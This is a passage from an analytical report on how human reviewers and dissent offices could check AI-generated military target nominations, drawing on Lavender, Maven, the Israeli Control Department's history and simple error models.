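*daily cap = reviewers × hours per shift / (hours per target × reviewers per target)*

If two reviewers each spent three hours on every target, the cap for 60 reviewers on eight-hour shifts would be 80 targets a day. A commander who wanted 160 would have to find another 60 reviewers or openly reduce the time per target. Either choice would leave a record, unlike a gradual drift from three hours to three minutes.

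The cap should apply to new entries in the bank. A limit on strikes alone would let unexamined names pile up, and commanders would be strongly tempted to use them on the first busy day. The cap would also need a rule against filling unused places. On a day with only 30 convincing nominations, a staff used to 80 might treat that number as a quota and lower its standards for the other 50, much as Lavender's users reportedly did.

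Neither Israel nor the United States has announced such a cap. Before Israel adopted the software, it had an unintended cap, because its analysts could produce only about 50 targets a year in Gaza. That was probably too few for a large war, but people had time to argue about each one.

Spending more time reviewing targets near civilians than isolated ones would use the same staff more efficiently. Suppose a system nominates 100 sites a day, 80 of them isolated radar stations or airfields and 20 of them in towns. If each isolated site gets 15 minutes and each town site gets eight hours, the reviews take 180 hours, which requires 23 people on eight-hour shifts. Giving all 100 sites eight hours would require 100 people. The reduction in staff would be much smaller in Gaza, where nearly every target is near civilians.

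The American military already does something like this for bystanders. Its method for estimating civilian harm has five levels, and staff move to a more detailed level when a simpler one cannot rule out significant harm. But the method mainly concerns people near a target, and in about half the incidents that Lewis and Ilachinski studied, the supposed target was itself civilian. A better tiered system would also send a target for deeper review when its identity is uncertain, such as when the latest image is old or the identification depends on one phone. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would similarly require staff to refer uncertain or anomalous outputs for further human review.

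A required delay would guarantee challengers time to object. An army might, for example, forbid attacks on a newly nominated building for 24 hours unless it posed an immediate threat. The delay would matter little for a bunker or a bridge. It could do harm if the staff simply let the day pass, because the intelligence would be a day older and someone would have to check it again before the attack. Commanders would also be tempted to call every target an immediate threat. Requiring a written reason for each exception, and counting the exceptions, would make such abuse harder to hide.

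### Hudson's stop rule

Hudson's July 2026 proposal would temporarily suspend the relevant AI system in comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm emerged. An independent review would examine the data and the approval process, and the Pentagon would have to explain the system's role publicly. Hudson does not propose banning military AI or treating every civilian death as proof of a crime.

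Hudson's proposal is modelled on the "error budget" in software engineering. When a service fails more often than its operators have agreed to tolerate, they stop releasing new versions until they have found and fixed the problem. Hudson replaces the agreed failure rate with a single grave event, so nobody has to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable. But someone still has to define "grave", "credible" and "comparable". A suspension limited to strikes on schools would achieve little, while one covering every Maven target in a region could halt most of an air campaign.

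The rule would protect later targets, because planners would have to work without the system or under closer review until investigators had finished. It would not let anyone contest the target that caused the harm. According to Hudson, the International Committee of the Red Cross has made a similar recommendation for reviews after attacks, and for retesting or suspending a system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality.

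The suspension rule has two practical problems. First, a suspension may begin long after the danger has passed. The Pentagon had still published no final conclusion about Minab when Hudson wrote, four months after the strike. Second, nobody can suspend "the relevant system" without knowing which systems contributed, and the Pentagon could not establish this for the 2024 strikes in Iraq. The rule would therefore need a prior requirement to record each system's role in every target.

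Senator Mark Kelly asked Admiral Cooper in a hearing whether he would bring back civilian-harm staff if investigators found an error in the targeting process, according to *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Kelly's office. Bringing them back would be a milder response to harm, since it would add people who could contest targets without switching anything off.

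Other critics want to go further than Hudson. In June 2026, more than 200 civil society groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. They argued that human-in-the-loop checks risk "rubber-stamping" killing, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that month, describes militaries rapidly bringing AI into decisions about whom to target and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. Caps and delays help only if human review can work when people have enough time, and the coalition doubts that it will.

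### Congress and the defence bill

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They probably spoke at the hearing announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026). The commission is a bipartisan House body that investigates human rights questions but cannot advance bills.

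The commission listed five witnesses for the hearing: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented a military that uses these systems. The commission also put Yuval Abraham's Lavender investigation in the hearing's record.

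Klasing had set out Amnesty's case in a June letter to the House Armed Services Committee, *Amnesty International USA’s Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) Markup* (2026), which applies the duty to verify to the Minab strike. Soon after the strike, news organisations and others established that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military compound since at least 2016. Klasing argues that American forces, with far better intelligence, could have learned this beforehand. This is strong evidence that more verification was feasible for that target, but it does not establish that AI selected the school. Klasing claims only that AI magnifies the risk of such failures.

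Congress is also considering rules for military AI in the 2027 defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the committee emphasised human judgement but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The table lists the provisions closest to targeting, mostly as Just Security describes them.

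| Provision | What it would require | Consequence for a single target |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, section 1647 | Commanders and operators can supervise, intervene in or end a system's use of force; the Pentagon sorts systems into two risk tiers and keeps a repository of failures | Someone must be able to stop an attack, but the tiers apply to systems, not to targets |
| Senate, section 1653 | Regulations keep a clear human chain of command for the use of force | Someone is answerable for the attack |
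| House, section 1524 | The Pentagon extends its autonomous weapons policy to software that materially influences decisions on force, including target development | The Pentagon could write rules for reviewing each target, but would choose their content |
| House, section 1502 | The Pentagon sets up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Mainly useful for later targets |

The House's section 1524 would probably change the most. The existing directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, covers weapons that select and attack targets and largely leaves out software that recommends a target to a person. Clark called extending it to such software a "big change". Only the Senate bill has a provision resembling training in dissent, which would require the military to train personnel to question, override or disengage an AI system's output.

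None of this sets a minimum time for review or a maximum number of targets. According to Just Security, neither the defence bill nor the separate Senate bills address the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations or specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. The wording of Senator Adam Schiff's bill could weaken single-target review, because it would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements". Under the second option, one officer could answer for hundreds of similar attacks without having examined any of them.

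Several other proposals are narrower. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in July by two Democrats and a Republican, that would require a human to make the final decision when the military uses lethal force. Officials say humans already do. Ansari's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) sought a report on how the military used AI to plan, target, carry out and evaluate its strikes in Iran. Senator Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, which would let an investigator see whether reviewers had ever rejected a target.

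The latest evidence suggests that the defence bill is not yet law. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the text passed by the full House with the Senate committee's version. In mid-November, Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). The two chambers have to agree on a single text, and they could drop any of these AI provisions before they do.

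### The military reply

Delaying a strike can lead to deaths. Klasing's letter, which is mostly about American conduct, also describes an Iranian ballistic missile that hit a synagogue in Beit Shemesh and killed nine Israeli civilians. If an air force finds a launcher while its crew is preparing to fire, a three-hour review may give the crew time to launch the missile. A mobile launcher can also drive away before the review ends.

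An enemy could also exploit a fixed cap. If Iran knew that American reviewers could handle 80 nominations a day, it could use up their time with cheap decoys. And limiting nominations doesn't necessarily limit force. Commanders who run out of approved targets might wait, but they might also order heavier fire against an area where they think the enemy is.

Defenders of the software add that people are not always better judges than machines. Just Security cites early tests in which Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures were once a good argument for human review, but they are old. If a current model outperforms analysts at the same task, a reviewer looking only at the same image may reject more correct identifications than wrong ones. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill partly reflects this reasoning. It would ban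 lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement, and would allow a waiver only if, among other conditions, the system's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's.

Faster analysis can also find civilians. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports that advocates say AI improves commanders' situational awareness and reduces their mental workload. The school in Minab had a public website with photographs of its pupils, so software could in principle have warned planners in seconds. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports congressional oversight but worries about controls that stay in force after the technology has improved. A cap based on three hours of review per target would be too low if better tools let a reviewer do the same work in 20 minutes, since the formula above would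 then permit 720 targets a day instead of 80.

These are good arguments against a single rule for every target, but they are much less persuasive against review of buildings that have stood in the same place for years. Hegseth told senators that AI gives the military an advantage in "targeting cycles", as quoted in Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). That advantage was presumably speed, and a commander could use some of the time saved to check a fixed building again.

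Neither side has offered the evidence that would best support its case. Officials have described procedures and given assurances, but have not published how many nominations reviewers reject or how long reviews take. Critics have testimony from officers, a terrible error at Minab, and the pace of the Iran campaign, which the monitoring group Airwars called "near unprecedented in modern conflict". That pace makes it hard to believe that every target was carefully reviewed, unless much of the work was done before the war, but it doesn't show which targets were not.

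## Do dissent offices work on the estimates they were built for?

System-level challenge, automated challengers and longer human review are all modeled on the dissent office, on the assumption that it works on strategic estimates. Most of the evidence comes from the Control Department, whose former officers openly say it changed little. In the third chapter of the Maarachot book, Shmuel Even, Shlomo Kashi and Victor Israel tell four stories from their time there, which they warn are one-sided testimony and not a full history. Their account of the department's failure to persuade is probably more reliable than their account of its foresight, although having been right and ignored also reflects well on them.

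### Four cases

In papers from 1998 to 2000, the department argued that attacks on Israel would fall if the army left southern Lebanon without Syria's consent. Yossi Baidatz, a former head of the Research Division, has called this a great success and the department's only one.

Aman's leaders debated the opposite cases at several meetings with the researchers concerned, then kept their own estimate. Opponents could object that no intelligence report supported the papers. Early in 2000, the Research Division's northern desk wrote an opposite case that reached much the same conclusion, but it changed nothing either. The department offered a new explanation for Hezbollah's attacks in May, but nobody replied.

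Prime Minister Ehud Barak's office was more receptive. According to Even and colleagues, who relied on accounts from Barak's military secretary and intelligence aide, the office considered the papers, and they helped Barak in discussions. But after taking office in 1999, Barak had told the chief of staff that the army would leave by July 2000 with or without a Syrian agreement. The papers probably gave him arguments for a decision he had already made.

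The army left in May 2000, and attacks across the border fell, as the department had forecast. Until 2006 Hezbollah kept most attacks to a disputed area around Shebaa. But the department had given two incompatible reasons for its forecast. Even's 1998 paper assumed that Hezbollah wanted Israel out and would not risk bringing it back. Kashi, who took over the department in November 1999, argued that Hezbollah wanted Israel to stay, because without an occupation it would lose its standing as Lebanon's defender. Both views predict fewer attacks after a withdrawal.

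The second case began in April 2003, when Kashi was teaching a class of naval intelligence officers to start from a hypothesis and then look for evidence. The class chose to test the prevailing view that Hezbollah had no good weapon against Israeli ships. Kashi asked whether Iran had a suitable weapon, whether it would refuse to supply it, and whether Hezbollah would turn it down. Iran made shore-to-sea missiles and had already given Hezbollah rockets with a range of 250 kilometres, so the class saw no reason for Iran to withhold the missiles or for Hezbollah to decline them. If the reasoning was sound, Israel had either failed to collect reports of such missiles or failed to understand the reports it had. Kashi searched the files and found several reports, some of which pointed to the C-802 missile.

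Kashi wrote to the navy's intelligence researchers the next day. They drafted a reply saying that they knew about the reports and that it made no sense for Iran to give an advanced missile to a terrorist organisation, but they never sent it. Kashi kept the question in a file of unsolved issues and reviewed it every month for three years, but did not press the navy again. On 14 July 2006, two days into the Second Lebanon War, the head of naval intelligence asked the staff whether Hezbollah had any weapon that threatened Israeli ships. Most said no. That evening a missile hit the warship *Hanit* and killed four of its crew.

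Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* presents this as one of the best-known cases where the Israeli devil's advocate made an impact. But the officers themselves conclude that the department affected neither the navy's estimate nor its preparations. Kashi did affect the inquiry that followed. Nobody had invited Kashi to testify, but in October Kashi learned by chance that the chief of staff was about to review the incident, and asked to attend. The investigators had blamed a lack of intelligence warning. Kashi told the meeting about the letter, the chief of staff accepted the point, and the investigators had to correct their findings.

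Of the four cases, this one most resembles a target nomination, because the question was whether Hezbollah had the missile and the evidence was already in the files.

In the third case, the department underestimated Syria's nuclear progress. In January 2006 a major in Aman's technology section suggested that Syria might be building a nuclear reactor near Deir ez-Zor. The section responsible for Syria mocked the idea in a presentation. That November the Control Department wrote that Syria was secretly doing research with possible nuclear uses but was still at an early stage. By early 2007 Israel had proof of a reactor well on its way to completion, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the site that September.

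Y.'s paper made a difference partly because it ended with a practical request to search the area for suspicious buildings near the river. Imagery analysts identified the right building within months. Y. also had a supportive commander and worked in a branch that specialised in nuclear programmes, whereas the Control Department had to cover everything. Even and colleagues think the case may favour doing this kind of critical work inside the research units. Y. admits to having misjudged the nuclear programmes of both Iraq and Libya, so the case doesn't suggest that dissenters have a special gift.

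The last case is the Arab Spring. In 2010 the Research Division expected power in Egypt to pass smoothly to someone in President Hosni Mubarak's circle. Amos Yadlin, then head of Aman, asked the department to argue the opposite case. In August the department argued that Egypt's security establishment did not want an inherited presidency, and that suppressed public anger would probably break out when Mubarak died or was close to death. The Research Division neither answered in writing nor took part in a discussion chaired by its own head or the head of Aman, although a procedure Yadlin had introduced in 2008 required it to do both.

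The desk that covered Egypt invited the department to present its paper on 17 January 2011. The desk's analysts asked for the presenters' personal opinion, and the presenters replied that an orderly succession was still likely, but that the risk of mass protest was higher than the desk believed. The revolution began eight days later, and Mubarak resigned in February.

On Syria, the department maintained from March 2011 that President Bashar al-Assad would probably survive, because Syrians feared sectarian chaos and the United States would not try to topple him. The Research Division thought his survival was unlikely and that a Sunni-dominated government would probably emerge in the medium to long term. A year later, the division replaced this forecast with five scenarios and gave no probabilities. When the book appeared in 2023, the department's forecast seemed to have been the better one,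 although Even and colleagues admit that its reasons were only partly right and that Russia and Iran had rescued Assad. Sunni rebels then overthrew Assad in December 2024, so which side forecast better depends on the date used to judge them.

### The warnings of September 2023

The department's most important test since then came just before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by Israel's Channel 12, describes four warnings. The head of the department sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at Aman's annual assessment session on the 26th, and repeated the argument the next day at a weekly debate before the head of Aman.

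The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The department argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, and the officer might have made the argument sharper with hindsight. But the notes were dated and went to many people, so the officer could hardly have invented them.

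The warnings did not change the estimate. In *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023*, Wagner (2024) writes that a week before the attack, senior army and defence officials still judged that Hamas was neither interested in war nor preparing for it. Wagner adds that the head of Aman reinforced this belief by playing down warnings from Gaza in briefings.

Others besides the department were worried. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) counts four documents from before 7 October that warned of a growing danger of war, two from Aman and two from the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. Aman had planned to circulate another on 8 October. Soldiers who watched the border had reported Hamas practising attacks on tanks and flying paragliders. In Unit 8200, a non-commissioned officer known as V. had also raised the alarm, and an analyst had matched Hamas's drills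 to a plan the unit called "Walls of Jericho". Officers in the division guarding Gaza thought Hamas could not carry out such a plan.

The department had an argument about why Hamas might attack, and people in Unit 8200 had evidence of how. The argument and the evidence would have been much harder to dismiss together. Wagner cites Erik Dahl's theory that intelligence prevents surprise when it gives specific, tactical warning to a receptive audience. The department's thesis, as the officer summarised it, was not specific, since "soon" gave commanders no date and no place to defend. V. and the border soldiers gave far more specific warnings, but their audience was still not receptive.

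One explanation, from *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), is that leaders' worldviews and priorities determine which warnings they accept. The paper argues that no technical or organisational fix can change this. The Lebanon papers fit that argument, because their most receptive reader was a prime minister who already wanted to withdraw. In 2023 the government was more interested in the West Bank, and was sending money to Gaza on the assumption that Hamas preferred stability. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, also blame politics but think better training and analytical practice could help. They believe Israel could have significantly contained the conflict if its leaders had paid more attention to the warnings.

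The head of Aman, Aharon Haliva, resigned in 2024, but a new chief does not necessarily give dissenters more influence. In June 2025 the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* still treated the extent of Israel's warning reforms as an open question. Dozens of active Aman reservists, some of them lieutenant colonels, complained to the state comptroller that rigid adherence to outdated ideas was stifling dissent, according to Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*. Unit 8200 has made a more concrete change by recruiting Arabic speakers, some of whom evaluate its AI systems, but this concerns the unit's own work, not the Control Department.

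Asaf Heller, a reserve colonel writing for Maarachot, thinks the trouble goes back decades. He says Aman improved its technology and operations but blurred the line between collecting intelligence and researching it, concentrated on tactical work, and neglected the methods of estimation. If Heller is right, a larger dissent office would contest weaker estimates without making the service better at estimation.

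### Competition as the measure of success

Even and colleagues would judge the department by whether it makes senior officers and analysts think differently and work more carefully, not by how often it was right. Because it costs so little, they argue, it needs to be right only a few times to pay for itself. Kobi Michael's INSS review quotes the book's epilogue, which likewise says the department succeeds when it "encourages competition over the interpretation". An analyst who expects a rival reading of the evidence has reason to check the assumptions behind an estimate before someone else does.

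This is a reasonable standard for questions such as whether Syria will go to war, because a service faces few of them and one lucky or unlucky forecast would dominate any score. But the department does not do especially well by it either. Even and colleagues conclude from their own cases that it had little ability to change Aman's estimates or the army's policy. Competition could also improve estimates before anyone writes a dissenting paper. That benefit would be hard to see, and the Lebanon case gives little sign of it. Analysts in the Research Division had a formal way to publish a personal opinion, but none of them used it on the withdrawal before it happened, apart from Kashi's earlier notes and the northern desk's opposite case.

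The benefit of competing analyses carries over only partly to target banks. Analysts could usefully argue over what "Hamas operative" should mean, or whether changing phones is a sign of militancy. A challenger who lost the argument might still force the other side to write a clearer definition. But when a particular house is nominated, someone has to decide whether to keep the entry or remove it. Suppose a bank has 1,000 entries, 100 of them wrong, and a dissent office gets four of the wrong ones removed. The analysts may have learned a great deal, but 96 wrong entries remain, and each could lead to someone's death.

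False objections also do more harm when they concern single targets. If the department had been wrong about Egypt, Aman would have lost a few hours in meetings. If a challenger wrongly persuades an army to drop a rocket crew from its list, the crew may kill people. Challenges to single targets must therefore be tested for accuracy, by measuring both the share of wrong nominations that the challengers catch and the share of correct ones that they wrongly reject.

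One advantage of targets over estimates is that they would make a dissent office easier to evaluate. In fifty years, the Control Department has produced a handful of famous cases, each unlike the others. A target bank could supply hundreds of similar judgements in a week, so the office could find out fairly quickly whether it was any good.

### Experiments on devil's advocates

Devil's advocates have done better in laboratory studies than in the Israeli cases. In a typical experiment, people work on a business problem. Some receive an expert's recommendation, some receive the recommendation with a critique of it, and others receive a rival plan built on opposite assumptions (dialectical inquiry). Charles Schwenk pooled such experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than expert advice alone. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*,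 Valacich and Schwenk summarise earlier research as showing that both the critique and the rival plan improve group performance.

The comparison favours the devil's advocate because the expert-advice groups had no organised challenge. These results do not show that an advocate would help an intelligence service more than spending the same hours on another ordinary review. In a more recent overview, *Improving deliberation*, Collins calls the research on devil's advocates mixed.

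Dissent also seems to work better when the dissenter sincerely disagrees. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of an assigned advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three. In a companion article the same year, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth and colleagues reported that an assigned advocate could even prompt people to think of more support for the view they already held.

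This is a problem for the opposite case, which the department may write whether or not it believes the argument. Some of the department's best-known dissent was sincere. The 1998 paper on Lebanon made an argument that Even believed, and the officer who warned about Hamas described the warning as a personal conviction. On Egypt, by contrast, the audience learned that the presenters largely agreed with the estimate they were attacking.

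Major Y. had a serious theory about the Syrian reactor but, worried about looking ridiculous, presented it as a basis for brainstorming. Y. titled the paper "Outside the Box" and included the alternative possibility that Syria had no military nuclear programme. This format let Y. put the idea in writing with less risk of ridicule, but Nemeth's results suggest that it also makes an idea easier to dismiss. A reviewer who objects to a target should therefore state whether the objection is sincere, especially if the officer who reads it has only a few minutes.

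Structured analytic techniques, which are closely related to devil's advocacy, are step-by-step methods designed to make analysts rely less on intuition. The Control Department has used several, according to the first chapter of the Maarachot book. In one of them, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list rival explanations and compare each piece of evidence with all of them. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested it on 50 intelligence analysts in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. Half received training in the technique and used it, and the other half worked as they liked. The analysts used a set of traits to judge which of several fictional tribes a person belonged to, a task similar to deciding whether someone belongs to an armed group.

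The trained analysts were better at recognising which information was useful, but their final judgements were slightly less accurate than the others'. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts helped far more, reducing the average error by 61%. For target nominations, this suggests that two or three independent estimates of the probability that a man is a militant may be more useful than one elaborate argument that he isn't.

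Wagner accepts that structured techniques don't remove some biases but still defends them, partly from experience teaching them. The techniques make analysts record how they reached a conclusion, so that someone else can check it. Wagner reports that Israeli military intelligence generally avoids such methods because it thinks they restrict creativity. A written record might not have made the estimate of Hamas more accurate, but it would have required analysts to explain why they were setting V.'s warning aside.

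### Other fields and other services

Target banks would be a new field for the Control Department, which has not done well in new fields before. According to the first chapter of the Maarachot book, even department heads with the right knowledge and talent struggled for legitimacy and relevance in operations and collection. Sternberg and colleagues would allow exceptions for questions close to research, such as whether a collection plan has the right priorities or what a long campaign has achieved. Reviewing the definitions behind a target bank might qualify, but checking whether a particular house is a command post would be much further from what the department knows.

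Kashi's letter about the C-802 shows the difficulty. Naval intelligence had its own specialists, who had read the same reports, thought they understood them better, and did not have to answer an outsider from Aman. A dissenter who questioned Unit 8200's training data would at least belong to the same directorate, but the specialists there would be even more confident in their expertise.

Dissent offices have also been hard to establish in other services. In the INSS review, Michael describes the book's fifth chapter as an account of failure in the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and in the Shin Bet. An attempt to create one body for the whole Israeli intelligence community also failed. The American programme proposed after the 1973 war never produced a unit, and Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, describes it as largely unknown. However, the CIA's Red Cell and the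 Dutch office both lasted well over a decade. Other services can evidently sustain such an office, though its survival doesn't prove that it improves their judgements.

Sternberg and colleagues also report that the department is most effective when the head of Aman trusts the head of the department. They call this a high positive correlation, but it appears to be a judgement based on history and interviews, not a statistical result. Success may also lead to trust, since a chief has more reason to trust an office whose papers have proved useful. The chief's support does not guarantee results. Yadlin had written the rule that required a response and personally requested the opposite case on Egypt, yet the Research Division still ignored it.

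This dependence would be a bigger problem with targets. The head of Aman also commands Unit 8200, which developed Lavender, and the army expects Aman to keep supplying targets in wartime. A chief might welcome a paper on Hezbollah's intentions but have much less patience with one that would remove 2,000 names from a target list.

### Testing a dissent office

A researcher with access to the Control Department's archive could answer much of the question about estimates. According to a note in the third chapter of the Maarachot book, the department issues many dozens of papers a year, only a few of which are formal opposite cases. The researcher could take every paper since the 2008 procedure, record what it claimed and whether the Research Division replied, and compare the division's estimates before and after. The researcher would also need similar, unchallenged estimates for comparison,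 because analysts change their minds for other reasons too. Unlike a selection of four stories, this study would include the department's forgotten failures.

Aman could make the comparison fairer by choosing at random which estimates the department challenges. If the department had 60 estimates worth challenging and time for 30, it could draw the 30 by lot. After a year or two, Aman could see whether the challenged estimates had become clearer, changed more often when new evidence arrived, or proved more accurate than the unchallenged ones.

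For targets, an army could run the test on old files where later evidence has established who or what the target was. It would give some files to reviewers ordered to argue against the nomination, and others to ordinary reviewers with the same information and time. If the ordinary reviewers caught 40% of the wrong nominations and the dissenters caught 60%, the army would need about 100 wrong nominations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If one file in ten is wrong, that means about 2,000 files, which would take one person a year at an hour each. A third group of reviewers, who had already expressed doubts about the files they received, would test whether sincere dissent works better here too.

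## Are wrong nominations shared errors or one-off errors?

Correcting a bad training label can clear hundreds of people from a target bank at once, but it doesn't help a man listed because he has the same name as a militant. A system-level challenge can remove only shared errors, whose cause also produces other wrong nominations. Someone has to find the one-off errors individually. How much a system-level challenge could achieve therefore depends on what proportion of wrong nominations are shared errors, which no army has published.

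### An illustrative model

Suppose a target bank holds N names and a share e of them are wrong. Of the wrong names, a share s are shared errors. A system-level challenge has a chance p of finding the shared cause and getting it fixed, while single-target review catches a fraction c of all wrong names. On average, the two methods remove this many wrong names:

*system-level challenge = N × e × s × p*

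*single-target review = N × e × c*

The figures of 37,000 names (N) and a 10% error rate (e) come from testimony about Lavender, and together they give 3,700 wrong names. The other values are invented. If 60% of the errors are shared (s = 0.6), there are 2,220 shared errors and 1,480 one-off errors. If a system-level challenge has a 50% chance of succeeding (p = 0.5), it removes 1,110 wrong names on average. If review catches 5% of all wrong names (c = 0.05), it removes 185.

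A c as low as 0.05 could still reflect a serious effort. If reviewers spent an hour on each file in a random tenth of the list and caught half the errors they saw, they would work 3,700 hours, or nearly two person-years. They would review 370 wrong nominations and remove 185 of them.

Because N and e appear in both formulas, they drop out of the comparison. The two methods remove equal numbers when

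*s × p = c*

In the example, s × p is 0.3, so review would have to catch 30% of all wrong names to match the system-level challenge. At the same detection rate, reviewers would need to read 60% of the list, which would take about 11 person-years. If p stays at 0.5 and c at 0.05, the system-level challenge does better than review if more than 10% of errors are shared. But if the office has so little access that p is also 0.05, review does at least as well whatever the value of s.

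An automated challenger could raise c by choosing which files people read. If it had the error rates from the proof-checking experiment, it would flag about 7,850 of the 37,000 names, including about 3,180 of the wrong ones. Reviewers who read only those files and caught half the errors would remove about 1,590 names in four person-years, more than the system-level challenge would. They would remove fewer if the challenger often made the same mistakes as the generating system.

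The number of names removed could also be far from the average of 1,110, depending on how many causes the shared errors have. If they all have the same cause, the challenge removes either 2,220 names or none, with equal odds. If there are ten causes of equal size and the office has an independent 50% chance of fixing each, it will remove between 666 and 1,554 names about nine times in ten. Real causes will differ in size, and one that has produced 1,000 errors is probably easier to find than one that has produced five.

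An army can also do both. If reviewers catch the same fraction of whatever errors remain, the combined total is

*N × e × (s × p + c − s × p × c)*

That is about 1,240 names. Review adds only 130 to the total, because the fix has already removed some of the names that reviewers would have caught. If reviewers shared the army's loose definition of a militant, approved every civil defence worker and caught only one-off errors, there would be no overlap and the total would be 1,295.

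The formula leaves out how the two methods could inform each other. If reviewers catch both kinds of error, about 111 of the 185 names they reject will have shared causes. Written reasons for those rejections would help a dissent office find those causes, which should raise p. But even if the shared errors were certain to be fixed, the 1,480 one-off errors would remain in the bank.

### Unequal harm and lost targets

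Counting names treats every mistake as equally serious. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., *New York Times*, 2024) cites Airwars' count of 136 strikes in Gaza that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023 alone. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes an American admission about two attacks in Yemen. These figures show how much the harm from one strike can vary, but they do not show that the targets were wrong.

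Suppose that 370 of the 3,700 wrong names belong to men in crowded buildings, where each strike would kill 20 people, and that a strike on any of the others would kill two. Striking them all would kill 14,060 people. A system-level challenge that removes 30% of both groups prevents 4,218 of those deaths on average, while reviewing a random tenth of the list prevents 703. If the reviewers spend the same 3,700 hours only on names in crowded buildings, they still remove 185 wrong names but prevent 3,700 deaths. If each strike on a crowded building would kill 50 people instead, this targeted review prevents 9,250 deaths and the system-level challenge prevents 7,548.

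Reviewers can concentrate on crowded buildings only if they know which ones are crowded. Kingsley reports that Israel often relied on a crude model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to estimate how many residents remained in each. Officers then typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. On 16 November 2023 a strike hit a house in Zeitoun where, according to two surviving brothers, 52 members of the Malaka family were sheltering. The brothers counted at least 42 dead. The army said it was aiming at a tunnel.

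The model's estimate would have been that only a handful of civilians were in the house. Reviewers who sorted their files by that estimate would have left the Malakas' house until last. Concentrating review where harm is greatest may therefore first require a system-level challenge to the estimate of harm.

Fixes can also delete valid targets. Suppose a successful fix removes all 2,220 shared errors along with 5% of the 33,300 valid names, or 1,665. Let v be that 5%, and let w be the cost of losing a valid target relative to the benefit of removing a wrong one. The fix is worth making if

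*e × s > w × (1 − e) × v*

With these numbers, the fix is worthwhile only if w is below about 1.3. A commander who thinks that losing a real militant from the list is twice as bad as keeping a civilian on it would refuse the fix. A narrower fix that deleted only 1% of valid names would be worthwhile up to a w of about 6.7. p does not matter here, because a fault that nobody finds leads to no deletions of either kind.

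Single-target review has the same weakness. If reviewers of a random tenth of the list wrongly rejected 5% of the valid names, they would remove about 167 real targets along with 185 wrong ones. But an army can restore a deleted name when it has better evidence and cannot undo a strike, which is a good reason to keep w low, at least for people who pose no immediate threat.

If commanders refilled the list from below the threshold, and 30% of the 2,220 replacements were wrong, 666 errors would return.

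### Documented causes

The 10% error rate from Unit 8200's sample counts wrong names but not their causes, so s can't be calculated from it. The rate itself is also open to doubt. If 90% of the 37,000 names were correct, the list contained 33,300 genuine militants, but the Guardian gives a pre-war American and Israeli estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. Lavender also marked members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, who could account for the difference, but only if the system had missed few people in either group.

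Testimony is more useful for identifying the causes of wrong nominations than for counting them. Most of it comes from Abraham's Lavender investigation. Six officers told Kingsley's team that Israeli databases of militants' phone numbers and addresses sometimes contained outdated information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a similar failure behind the Minab strike, where an analyst's note was missed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow and dense foliage hinder Maven's detection, and that its accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts where the weather abruptly changes the landscape.

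| Cause | Kind of error | Reason for sorting it this way | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels that count civil defence workers as militants | Shared | The model gives higher scores to everyone with similar habits | Abraham |
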